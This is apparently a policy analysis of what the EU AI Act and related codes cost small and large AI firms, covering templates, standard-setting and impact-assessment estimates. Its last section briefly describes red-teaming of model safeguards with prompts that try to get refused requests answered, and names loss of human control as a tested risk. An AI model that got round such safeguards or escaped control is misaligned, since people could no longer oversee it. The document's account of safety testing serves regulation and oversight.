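A hospital may trust a large software company because it has bought from that company before. It has no such history with a start-up and cannot easily tell whether the start-up's product is sound. If every seller must test and document its product, the hospital has less reason to prefer a company it already knows.

Niestadt's briefing cites Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who call the Act's requirements "guardrails, not barriers" and suggest they could increase public trust and give firms the legal clarity to innovate with more confidence. The civil rights group Liberties (2026) also expects small and medium-sized firms to be among the main beneficiaries of legal certainty. Some founders agree. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's press release supporting SB 53, Darius Emrani of the start-up Scorecard says transparency made self-driving cars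 safer and could speed up the safe use of AI agents.

These predictions and endorsements do not show that a start-up has won customers by complying. The benefit also depends on what the buyer can check. A hospital learns more from an independent assessor's certificate than from a seller's own declaration, but under the AI Act sellers of hiring software assess themselves. If regulators rarely check those declarations, a careless seller can make the same claims as a careful one, and buyers will go back to relying on reputation.

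### ITIF and the burden on large American companies

Some opponents of the AI Act complain that it costs large companies too much. Nagrath (2026) argues this in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. She writes that 12 developers, seven American and one European, have probably trained models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

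 The other four are from elsewhere. American chatbots account for more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. She adds that American companies supply many high-risk products, such as Palantir's police software in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands.

Nagrath's figures show which companies supply the European market but don't measure what those companies spend on compliance. They still support the defenders' claim that the strictest model duties apply to very few firms, even though Nagrath is a critic of the law.

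Her complaint and a16z's claim that AI laws protect large companies can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Adding 19 small firms to the two in the earlier burden ratio example gives one large firm that pays €10.2 million a year and 20 small firms that pay €4.2 million between them. The large firm bears 71% of the total cost but could still gain on its small competitors, because it pays about 1% of its revenue while each of them pays 21%.

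Nagrath and a16z also have different competitors in mind. She worries about Chinese companies, which sell little in Europe and so face few costs under the Act. An American company could become less competitive against them in Africa or Southeast Asia while gaining an advantage over a start-up in Berlin.

Her point about fines is a better reason to think the Act is hard on large companies. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, with lower ceilings for less serious violations. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its highest possible fine would be $19.7 billion. That is more than its projected annual AI revenue, which Nagrath puts at $13 billion. A start-up that sells only AI would risk at most 7% of its AI revenue. But fines are separate from the cost of compliance, since a company that obeys the law doesn't pay them.

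### Duties passed down by contract

The main objection to putting duties on the model's maker is that a powerful supplier can pass much of the burden back to its customers. A contract cannot remove the supplier's own duties to a regulator, but it can make the customer pay if the product causes harm. The supplier can also provide thin documentation and leave the customer to fill the gaps. In the example with 1,000 customers, suppose each still has to do half of its own investigation, at a cost of €10,000. The total rises from €1.3 million to €11.3 million, which wipes out more than half of the saving.

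Legislators expected some of this, so the Act provides for model contract terms as well as a written agreement between supplier and provider. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance hoped that small firms could use such terms to offset the economic dominance of large companies. But the terms are voluntary, so a large supplier can refuse a start-up's request to use them.

Customers can also add pressure. A bank might send every software supplier the same long questionnaire, even those whose products the law does not treat as high-risk. A start-up then has to answer it or lose the sale. A post on Futurium, a European Commission forum, says that every new platform partner makes a small firm redo its compliance work from scratch, at its own expense.

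The evidence for either problem is thin. The Alliance bases its warning on the unequal size of the two sides and cites no contracts, and the Futurium post does not measure how much work partners demand. The interview study *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) found that companies' main obstacle was overlapping EU rules, such as those for medical devices, machinery and financial services, rather than the AI Act itself. Small firms often had trouble working out which rules applied and how to show compliance with several at once. This supports the complaint about duplicated work, but the study attributes the problem to legislation rather than to suppliers or customers.

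Even if large suppliers pass their costs on to the firms that build on their models, removing the suppliers' duties would not help those firms. They would have no more bargaining power than before, and they would lose their legal right to the information they need.

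## Two views of shared templates and codes of practice

Defenders of AI laws want one company to document a model for all of its customers, and supporters of shared templates apply the same reasoning to the documents themselves. One group of drafters can work out what a technical file should contain and set it down in a template, code of practice or standard, so that hundreds of firms don't each have to. Supporters argue that this would lower small firms' costs without exempting them from any requirements. Critics reply that large companies can best afford to take part in the drafting, and that the resulting documents tend to suit those companies.

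### One draft, many users

Suppose n firms each spend F on writing a document from scratch. If they share a template, somebody spends D on drafting it and each firm spends a on adapting it to its own product:

saving = nF − (D + na) = n(F − a) − D

F here is only the part of a firm's fixed cost that goes into one document. In a hypothetical example, 200 firms would each spend €40,000 to write the document themselves, and a shared template would cost €500,000 to draft.

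| | No template | Template that fits well | Template that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting cost | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Cost to each firm | €40,000 | €15,000 | €38,000 |
| Cost to all 200 firms | €8 million | €3 million | €7.6 million |
| Total | €8 million | €3.5 million | €8.1 million |

With 200 firms, the template that fits well saves €4.5 million and the one that fits badly loses €100,000. At that number, a template pays for itself only if adapting it costs each firm less than €37,500. With 2,000 firms, even the badly fitting template would save €3.5 million in total, but each firm's cost would fall by only 5%.

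The adaptation cost depends on the kind of work involved. A template can list the facts to record and set their order, but the firm still has to measure the software's error rate and find out where the training data came from. If €30,000 of the €40,000 goes into establishing the facts, no template can bring the cost below €30,000 unless it requires fewer facts.

If a public authority pays for the drafting, the good template cuts the cost of the document from 4% of revenue to 1.5% for a firm with €1 million in revenue. A firm with €1 billion in revenue saves the same €25,000, which is only 0.0025% of its revenue. Templates therefore narrow the gap between the firms' burden ratios, as long as adaptation costs both firms the same.

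Small-business groups have asked for this kind of help for years. In its comments on the EU code, ACT (2024) requested "pre-designed templates" for documentation, risk assessment and transparency. After the July 2026 amendments, ACT complained that legislators had mostly changed the legal text and not supplied the compliance toolkit it wanted. Petri Salminen, president of the small-business federation SMEunited, said small firms need "clear rules and adapted tools" before they start work on compliance (EUbusiness, *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness*, 2025).

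A firm that starts before the official template is available can pay twice. In the example, it spends €40,000 writing its own document and another €15,000 moving it into the template, for a total of €55,000. This helps explain why SMEunited, as Niestadt reports, wanted the high-risk duties to begin only once standards and guidance were available. In February, ACT (2026) also supported tying the duties to their availability, saying that standards let companies invest in compliance with more confidence.

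### Legal certainty and comparison

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that a firm that complies in its own way must make an extensive effort to show the regulator that its methods work as well as those in the code. Paul Nemitz is a former European Commission director and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society. ICAEW's *European Commission unveils AI code of practice* reports that the Commission says it will focus on checking whether companies that follow the code keep to it.

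In *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency*, the Commission makes a similar offer for its second AI code, which covers labelling AI-generated content. That offer may matter to more small firms, since many sell products that generate text or images and few train large models.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter also expected savings from shared work. Their chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) recognises the efficiency of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. A shared test works much like a template, because one lab can design it and many can run it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs call their text the best framework of its kind and a possible starting point for global standards.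 If other countries accepted it, a company could write one document for several markets.

Shared documents can also help customers, a benefit the formula leaves out. A hospital can compare five suppliers more easily if all five report the same error rates under the same headings. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standardised disclosures would let insurers, auditors, buyers and investors judge AI risks better. But comparison works best when every firm answers the same questions, and relief for small firms often means asking them fewer, which saves them money but gives customers less to compare.

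### The cost of taking part in drafting

The first argument against shared documents is that not every company can afford to help write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how this works for the AI Act's harmonised standards in *Bias baked in* (2025). A joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards. To take part, a company pays a membership fee to a national standards body, asks to join its delegation and usually covers its experts' travel. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One expert told the group that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

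Participation in standard-setting is a fixed cost. If an expert who spends half the week on committee work costs €50,000 a year, a firm with €1 million in revenue spends 5% of its revenue to send one. A firm with €1 billion in revenue could send ten for 0.05%. Even among committee members, few draft the text. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write. The EU pays an organisation to represent small firms in standard-setting, but that organisation has no vote.

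Corporate Europe Observatory used mostly LinkedIn to identify 143 people who seemed to belong to the joint committee, and found that 55% worked for corporations or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. The count also does not separate small companies from large ones, so it is better evidence of industry's influence relative to civil society than of Microsoft's influence relative to a start-up. The Commission replied that technical standards need industry's knowledge and that civil society was better represented than in other areas of product safety.

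A small firm can use a standard without having a seat on the committee that writes it. If the standard is neutral, the firm benefits when Microsoft pays for the drafting. The cost of a seat matters only if committee members can shape the standard to favor their employers.

### Drafts based on large companies' practice

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, and that companies send in their internal policies. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said. A company has less to change if the final text is close to its own policy.

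The adaptation cost then differs between firms. Suppose ten of the 200 firms in the example are large and helped write the template, so they adapt to it for €2,000 each, while the 190 small firms pay €38,000 each. The ten large firms save €380,000 in total, as much as the 190 small firms combined.

Even so, each small firm in this example saves €2,000 by using the template. It loses only if the template replaces a cheaper way to comply. If regulators would have accepted a €20,000 document suited to a simple product but now expect every firm to follow the €38,000 template, the small firm pays €18,000 more. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether firms can still comply in another way.

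Large companies do not always get the text they want. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, American technology companies pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited, as the AI Act's quality management standard. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the standards committee, objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations and their processes, while the Act covers products. The committee agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed work on the Act's standard by more than a year, which probably hurt the small firms waiting for it more than it hurt Microsoft.

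The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw want industry to have less control over the drafting. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they argue that well-resourced companies can steer standards towards their commercial interests. For politically contested digital products, they want the Commission to take charge through "common specifications". Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) see a similar problem in the code. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, they say they think large platforms are becoming "co-stewards" of regulation.

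Much of this criticism, however, is about weak rules, which don't raise rivals' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory says large companies want light standards that are hard to enforce. Its later report on the code also accuses them of weakening the text (covered for Euronews in Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). ACT's complaint is more directly about competition. In a comment on the code's third draft, it saw progress but said small firms were "still being sidelined in practice".

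### A duty that grows with the leaders' spending

Under the code's safety chapter, companies will often have to use methods that are "at least the state of the art". If the richest labs define the state of the art, smaller developers' costs can rise without any change in the rules. For example, if a lab with €10 billion in revenue spends €10 million, or 0.1%, on testing a model, a developer with €50 million in revenue would have to spend 20% of it to match that. If the lab doubled its testing budget to 0.2% of revenue, the smaller developer would have to spend 40%.

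The example assumes that matching a method means matching the money spent on it. But a published test may cost far less to run than it cost to invent, and the chapter requires methods of a certain quality, regardless of cost. Samwald and colleagues also say that the depth of the work should be proportionate to the risk, that small and medium-sized providers should have simpler ways to comply where proportionate, and that the EU's AI Office may help them with external evaluations, though "may" leaves the amount of help open.

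Another provision lets a developer skip external evaluation if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model" already assessed or on the market. This should help developers that trail the frontier. But the developer must know the reference model well, and the chapter presumes such knowledge only for the developer's own models and for models whose parameters and other necessary information it can obtain. An established lab can therefore use its previous model, while a newcomer has to find another company that shares this information.

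The chairs say in their statement that they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and they warn that the 10^25 FLOP threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest it. Otherwise, a developer well behind the leaders could face duties that the chairs designed for OpenAI and Google.

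### Voluntary documents that customers and courts expect

A company can refuse to sign a voluntary code, but its customers, its insurer and the courts may still expect it to follow the code. In Jahangir's *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi says that the code "will set the regulatory benchmark". Nemitz and Oueslati argue that American courts could treat a failure to follow it as negligence. They also point out that the Commission can approve the code for general use even if the large companies don't sign it. They cite no judgment to support their prediction about negligence, and they are writing about large AI companies.

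Insurers could require smaller firms to disclose more than the law does. Tomei and colleagues cite cyber insurance as a precedent, because cyber insurers charge less for good security and may refuse customers with poor security. An AI insurer could likewise ask for a standard disclosure before offering cover. A start-up legally allowed to file a short form might then have to complete the long one to get insured.

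Tomei and colleagues see this pressure as an advantage because it rewards safer products without new legislation. A start-up could also save work if its insurer and all its customers accepted the same shared document instead of their own questionnaires, but it would have more work if they asked for both.

### Paperwork without safety

Another objection is that forms may produce documents without making anything safer. Shrishak says that a company that takes every prescribed step to find and correct bias in its data "can tick all the boxes", yet its system may still cause harm. Hallensleben concedes that standards tend to prescribe a process rather than a result, which makes the result harder to enforce. Oleart and Flores Moleón describe the cooperation that the EU code requires as "a permanent documentation regime".

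AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) takes the opposite view, predicting that the code will push frontier developers towards safer practices by turning general duties into concrete standards. The code's safety chapter requires testing as well as forms, so the objection applies more strongly to a template that a firm can complete without running any tests.

If the critics are right, a cheaper form isn't much of a benefit. A low adaptation cost could mean that the drafters have already done the difficult analysis for everyone or that they have removed the difficult questions, and the formula counts both as savings.

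### Six questions that divide the views

A group's opinion of the laws does not reliably predict its opinion of shared documents. ACT considers the AI Act's duties too heavy and wants more templates, while Corporate Europe Observatory wants strict rules but distrusts companies' role in writing the details. The table lists the six factual questions behind these disagreements. Findings in the middle column would support a16z's view that compliance costs protect large companies, except in the last two rows, where they would support the critics of shared documents. Findings in the right-hand column would support the defenders of the laws or of shared documents.

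| Question | Large companies gain if | Small firms can cope if |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cost to bring a high-risk product into compliance? | The fixed cost takes a large share of a small firm's revenue | The cost is modest, or careful sellers already do most of the work |
| What do evaluations and red-teaming cost a model developer? | Small developers need expensive tests too | Only rich labs need the expensive tests |
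| Did earlier regulations drive out small firms? | Rules caused small firms to close or stay out, and large ones took their customers | Small firms survived, or left for other reasons |
| Do size thresholds and exemptions protect small developers? | Small developers cross the thresholds, or customers demand full compliance anyway | The thresholds spare small developers in practice |
| Do model cards and documentation templates save small firms work? | Adapting a template costs a small firm nearly as much as starting afresh | Adapting it costs much less, for small firms as well as large ones |
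| Does the EU code of practice help small developers? | It fits the largest labs' methods, and others have no cheaper way to comply | Small developers spend less by following it than by proving compliance themselves |

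## What it costs to bring a high-risk AI product into compliance

The most widely quoted figures for the cost of the AI Act's high-risk duties come from a single study, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the Commission. They finished it in April 2021, more than three years before the Act came into force. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a firm that does none of the required work already would spend €29,277 to meet the planned requirements for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the investment. It also estimates that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get a single product approved, and €71,400 a year after that.

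The two estimates rest on different methods, and much of the later confusion comes from mixing them.

### Where the 17% comes from

The 17% comes from the standard cost model, a method that Dutch officials devised for estimating the burden of paperwork. The analyst breaks each legal duty into activities, looks up how long each activity takes in a standard table, and multiplies by a wage:

cost = hours × hourly wage + purchases

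Renda and colleagues estimated the time needed to meet the five requirements that the Commission had announced in 2020, which covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. They used a German government table of times for tasks such as filling in forms, checking data and holding meetings. The total was 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour, the average labour cost in the information and communication sector. They then added €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's year, which brought the total to €29,277.

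The wage of €32 an hour is probably too low. Most experts at the team's workshop said it did not reflect what AI specialists earn. If labour cost twice as much, the total would be about €53,000, or 31% of the investment.

The €170,000 is also a rough number, taken from the price guides of web and software firms, which quoted $6,000 to $300,000 for a custom AI system. Renda and colleagues thought the exact value didn't matter because they used it as a unit of measurement. A product that costs €340,000 counts as two units and has twice the compliance cost.

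This assumption makes compliance cost proportional to development cost, so the share is 17% for every product, and the model can't show whether small projects carry a heavier burden. If the €29,277 were instead a fixed cost, it would be 59% of the budget of a €50,000 product and under 2% of the budget of a €1.7 million product. The real cost is presumably somewhere between fixed and proportional, since a complex system needs more testing than a simple one.

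Most firms already do some of this work, so Renda and colleagues subtracted a credit for existing practice. This lowered their estimate of the average cost by 2025 to €18,629, or 11% of the investment. They also estimated the credit rather than measuring it. They ranked industries by how intensively they use data, assumed that the IT industry would avoid half of the cost, and scaled the other industries accordingly.

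### The quality management system

The larger figures depend heavily on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Eleven workshop participants then answered a survey about his numbers, and six thought them the most realistic available.

| Cost for a 100-person company | No quality system yet | Quality system in place |
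|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Train staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Write up the system for an auditor | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Set up an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audits of both systems | €65,100–97,650 | €65,100–97,650 |
| Document one product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of the product's file | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
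| Total before launch | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Each year afterwards | €71,400 | €71,400 |

(In the original table the two column headings are the wrong way round, but the text makes clear which is which.)

The widely quoted €193,000 to €330,050 therefore covers more than a quality system. About a third of it is for outside audits and review. Sellers of hiring software assess their own products, so they don't have to pay for that part, which lowers the range to between €124,900 and €224,900.

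The €71,400 covers €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee to look after the system. Renda and colleagues write that a company with an existing quality system would have employed this person anyway, yet their table lists the same €71,400 for it. The additional annual cost for such a company should be much closer to €9,000, or close to zero if it assesses itself.

To estimate costs for smaller companies, they assumed that half of each set-up and audit cost is fixed and that the other half grows with the number of staff. They treated the annual costs as entirely fixed. For a company with no quality system, the first-year total is:

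| Staff | First-year cost, one product | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The company with 100 staff has ten times as many people as the company with 10, but pays only about one and a half times as much. This is the disadvantage that a16z describes. In research paid for by the Commission, Renda and colleagues also warned that the upfront cost could be an entry barrier for small and medium-sized firms, and some interviewees said they might avoid regulated products altogether. The half-and-half split is an assumption, so the table illustrates the disadvantage but doesn't measure it.

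### What the Commission's €10,000 covered

The European Commission published its own impact assessment the same month, based on the same study. It estimated a maximum cost of about €10,000 per product, but counted only three of the five requirements to reach that figure.

| Requirement | Cost per product | In the €10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Yes |
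| Information for users | €3,627 | Yes |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | No |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 |

The Commission left out the cost of accuracy and robustness because any competent company has to make sure its product works. It left out human oversight because the customer who uses the system usually pays for it. It then reduced the remainder by about a third to account for what companies already do, which gave €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4% of the investment. If a product needs an outside assessor, reviewing its file would cost another €3,000 to €7,500.

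Both exclusions are defensible in principle. But the accuracy and robustness line includes tests by outside security specialists, which are a new cost for a start-up that has never bought them. In a short 2021 analysis, *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson also criticised the Commission's figures and listed points that the Commission should explain further.

The omission of quality management system costs is more serious. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had such a system and that including the cost would be "misleading". The impact assessment makes this argument for makers of products that outside assessors already check and for sellers of remote biometric identification. A start-up selling hiring software is neither, but the Act still requires it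 to have a quality management system.

Even the low estimate is a significant cost for the smallest firms. The Commission compared its estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 with the average company's annual value added, which was €69,000 for firms with fewer than ten employees and €71.6 million for large firms. The cost is about 10% of annual value added for the very small firm and 0.01% for the large one. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the average very small firm is more likely to be a shop or a builder than an AI developer.

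### The dispute over €31 billion and €400,000

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, published a much higher estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* said that a small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system would face compliance costs of up to €400,000. According to ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), the €31 billion total did not include effects that are hard to quantify, such as founders leaving Europe.

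That September, CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the Center had "probably" multiplied the 17% by the highest forecast of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The arithmetic supports this. The study's highest forecasts for those five years add up to €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion.

CEPS made two corrections. The duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and most firms deserve some credit for what they already do. The whole calculation is:

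total cost = investment × share in scope × 17.2% × (1 − credit)

| Assumptions for 2021–2025 | Total cost |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no credit | €31.3 billion |
| 10% of systems, no credit | €3.1 billion |
| 10% of systems, with credit | €2.4 billion |
| 10% of systems, with credit, plus outside assessment of each | €4.4 billion |

The share of AI systems in scope makes by far the largest difference. CEPS was clearly right on this point, since the Center had applied to every AI system in Europe a cost that only high-risk systems would bear. The last row shows that CEPS's reply was also incomplete, because the study had estimated the cost of outside assessment separately. The figure in that row is too high for the law as adopted, which lets most sellers of systems for the listed uses do their own assessments.

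According to ITIF, Mueller said before CEPS published its objections that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. His report put about 35% of the economy in high-risk sectors, including education, finance and health. CEPS answered that the Act regulates particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students or decides who is admitted, but not software that plans the timetable. The 10% was also an assumption, and the Commission's range was 5% to 15%. If 35% of investment had been in scope, the cost without credit would have been €11 billion.

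CEPS was less convincing about the €400,000. It objected that the study's actual figures were €193,000 to €330,000 for a new quality system and €71,400 for annual maintenance, and that the Center had probably just added the two highest. The Center probably did, but Renda and colleagues also added them, giving €401,450 as the highest first-year cost for a company with 100 employees and no quality system. The Center's real mistake was to apply the figure to a "small business", which in EU law has fewer than 50 employees. The study's highest figure for a company with 50 employees is €319,000. CEPS was also right that a company would pay about €400,000 only in the first year, and only if it had no quality system.

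Neither total matches what firms spent. The study assumed the law would take effect in 2022, but the high-risk duties did not apply in any of the five years it forecast.

### Four estimates for one company

*The AI Act*, a 2022 paper from the Italian consultancy Intellera (Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues), estimates what the law would cost a typical AI company. The company it models has 150 employees, 50 of them developers, and revenue of €23.2 million, 15% of which goes to research and development.

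| Scenario | Method | Annual cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The study's cost per €170,000, applied to all revenue | €3.98 million | 17.3% |
| 2 | The same, applied to research and development only | €611,000 | 2.7% |
| 3 | Software subscriptions plus 4% of research and development | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| 3b | As scenario 3, with help from publicly funded innovation hubs | €229,444 | 1.0% |

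The first scenario treats all of a company's revenue as the cost of developing a high-risk product, which is implausible for any company with sales staff, offices or profits. Pellegrino and colleagues conclude that few small or medium-sized firms could bear this cost, which would keep them out of the regulated market. The second scenario is a fairer use of the same method, but it still assumes that everything the company develops is high-risk. If only a tenth of its development work were high-risk, the cost would fall to about €76,000.

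The paper describes the third scenario as the most realistic. Its costs are €146,400 for software subscriptions, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for outside assessment of one product. The subscriptions include €71,400 for a quality management "platform", but that figure covers an annual audit and a full-time employee, not software. The amount for compliance work is 4% of research and development spending, the midpoint of a 2% to 6% range. The paper attributes this range to evidence it does not present.

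The third scenario also leaves out the cost of setting up the quality system, and none of the four includes the continuous risk management that the Act requires. The 1.3% is therefore a plausible running cost for an established company of this size, but not a sound basis for a start-up's budget.

In the last scenario, the hubs take over all the record-keeping and half the work of informing users. Pellegrino and colleagues assume the hubs would do this for free, so part of the saving is a cost shifted to taxpayers.

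### What the Commission conceded in 2025

By November 2025 the European Commission was more cautious about its own numbers. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to delay the high-risk duties, said there were "no reliable calculations" of what the existing rules cost businesses. It repeated the €10,000 figure but said costs would rise significantly if harmonised standards were not available in time. The standards bodies had already missed their August 2025 deadline.

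The staff put the likely increase at 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The figure comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. Only 44 replied, and nearly half of them had more than 750 employees.

| Expected increase in compliance cost without standards | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | 20% |
| 50–80% | 13% |
| 20–50% | 27% |
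| Could not say | 40% |

The document does not explain how these answers produce 34%. Using 80% for the first group and the midpoints of the next two gives exactly that average, but only if the companies that could not say are counted as expecting no increase. Without those companies, the average is about 57%. The Commission therefore seems to have understated the increase its respondents expected, though with so few replies neither number is very reliable.

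The first assessment also did not cover duties that the Parliament and member states added later, such as making sure that staff understand the AI systems they work with. In the same survey, 36% of respondents put the added cost of this duty at up to €10,000 a year, and 17% put it at €10,000 to €50,000. The Commission assumed an average of €1,000 per company, reasoning that large firms were overrepresented in the survey and that many firms train their staff anyway.

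Some costs appear in none of these estimates. When the Commission asked small and medium-sized firms about their difficulties with the Act, the most common answer, given by 30%, was that they were unsure whether and how it applied to them. A firm can spend a lot on lawyers before it learns that its product is not high-risk. Renda and colleagues left out legal fees because they vary so much, and did not estimate the cost of delayed market entry.

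### One product, two firms

The cost of compliance depends heavily on whether a firm already has a quality system, as a worked example shows. Two companies each build hiring software for €170,000. One has 10 employees and €1 million in revenue, and the other has 5,000 employees and €1 billion. Both assess their own product, so neither pays an outside assessor.

The work on the product itself costs about €34,000. This is the study's €29,277 plus €4,800 for compiling the technical file, which Renda and colleagues based on the 150 hours it takes to document a laptop. The total doesn't subtract anything for work either firm already does, so it is on the high side.

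Under the study's formula, setting up a quality system costs the small firm €44,000 to €88,000. The example uses the midpoint, €66,000, and adds €62,400 for the employee who maintains the system. Upgrading an existing system costs about €3,000.

The study has no figures for companies with more than 100 employees, so the large firm's costs are invented. The firm pays €1 million to set up a system and €312,000 a year for five people to run it, or €100,000 to upgrade a system it already has.

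| First-year cost (share of revenue) | 10 employees | 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| First product, no quality system | €162,000 (16%) | €1.35 million (0.13%) |
| First product, quality system in place | €37,000 (3.7%) | €134,000 (0.013%) |
| Each further product | €34,000 (3.4%) | €34,000 (0.003%) |

The small firm without a quality system spends almost as much on compliance as it spent developing the product. The familiar figure of 17% of investment is far too low for this firm because it excludes the quality system. If the firm already has one, compliance costs 22% of the investment, fairly close to the familiar figure.

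A firm that had to build a system for its first product pays much less for the second. Launching two products in the same year would cost the small firm €196,000, or €98,000 each. But a start-up usually has one product, and it has to pay for the whole system before it knows whether that product will sell. The large firm probably had a system already, so the most realistic comparison may be 16% of revenue for the small firm against 0.013% for the large one.

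The least reliable number in the small firm's total is the €62,400 for a full-time employee to maintain the paperwork, since a company of ten is unlikely to hire one for a single product. If an existing employee does it one day a week, the first-year cost falls to about €112,000. Simplified documentation could also reduce the product's share of the cost. But higher wages would raise nearly every item, and a product that needs an outside assessor would cost the small firm roughly €29,000 to €49,000 more in the first year.

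### What nobody has measured

No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, the first of which begin in December 2027. Every figure above is therefore a forecast, and most reuse the numbers from 2021. In 2025 the Commission still estimated the number of affected companies by assuming that a third of the firms that use AI also develop it and that about 10% of those developers make high-risk systems.

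The most useful missing number is the share of small AI firms that already have a quality management system, because having one cuts the first-year cost in the example by €125,000, more than any other single change. Commission staff said in 2021 that most AI companies had one, but neither the impact assessment nor the study contains a count. The claim is plausible for makers of medical software, which need such a system under other laws, but much less plausible for a two-year-old company that screens job applications.

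Researchers would also need records of hours and invoices from firms of different sizes bringing the same kind of product into compliance, for both a first product and a second. The hours should separate work done because of the Act from testing that a careful seller would have done anyway, since the gap between the Commission's €10,000 and the study's €29,277 depends mostly on that distinction. The sample would have to include large companies, because data from small firms alone could show that compliance is expensive but not how much the law disadvantages them relative to large firms. A sample drawn only from firms that comply would also miss those that dropped a high-risk product, or never started one, because of the expected cost.

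## What evaluations and red-teaming cost a model developer

A company that trains a model near the frontier has different compliance costs from one that sells hiring software. It has to find out what its model can do, including things nobody designed it to do, which takes experts and computing time as well as paperwork. No frontier lab seems to have published a budget for this work, so any estimate has to start from what the rules require and what similar work costs elsewhere.

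### What the EU code asks for

Appendix 3 of the EU code's safety chapter details this work. A developer that signs the code must cover at least four risks: that the model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, that it helps with large cyberattacks, that it manipulates people on a large scale, and that humans lose control of it. At a minimum, the developer runs a full round of tests before putting the model on the market. At other times it runs lighter tests, often automated, that don't have to meet Appendix 3's requirements.

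The testing team must understand both AI models and the risk being tested. Samwald and colleagues list some qualifications that would indicate this expertise, such as a PhD, three years' work in the field, or having developed a widely used evaluation method. Few people know both virology and network security, so covering four risks usually takes several specialists.

A test must also draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. The developer has to equip the model at least as well as a capable criminal would, because a low score from a badly equipped model proves little. The developer must then red-team its safeguards, for example with prompts meant to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse.

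Appendix 3 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. The computing budget must cover long runs and reruns, and engineers need time to find software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate time, information and access. A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already assessed, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

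| Part | What the money buys | How the cost grows as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Experts on each risk and engineers to run the tests | Slowly, since even a weak model needs a team |
| Test design | Tasks, graders and human results for comparison | Fast, because models outgrow old tests |
| Computing time | Running the model on every task | Fast, because harder tasks take longer runs |
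| Reruns | Repeated runs that make the result reliable | In step with computing time |
| Outside evaluators | Independent experts' fees | Moderately, as the tests get longer |
| Secure access | Protected test environments and staff to supervise them | In jumps, when a model becomes dangerous to test |

All six of these costs are fixed, because they don't rise with the number of users. A developer pays for most of a quality management system once, but has to repeat much of its testing for every new model.

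### The Future Society's estimate from 2023

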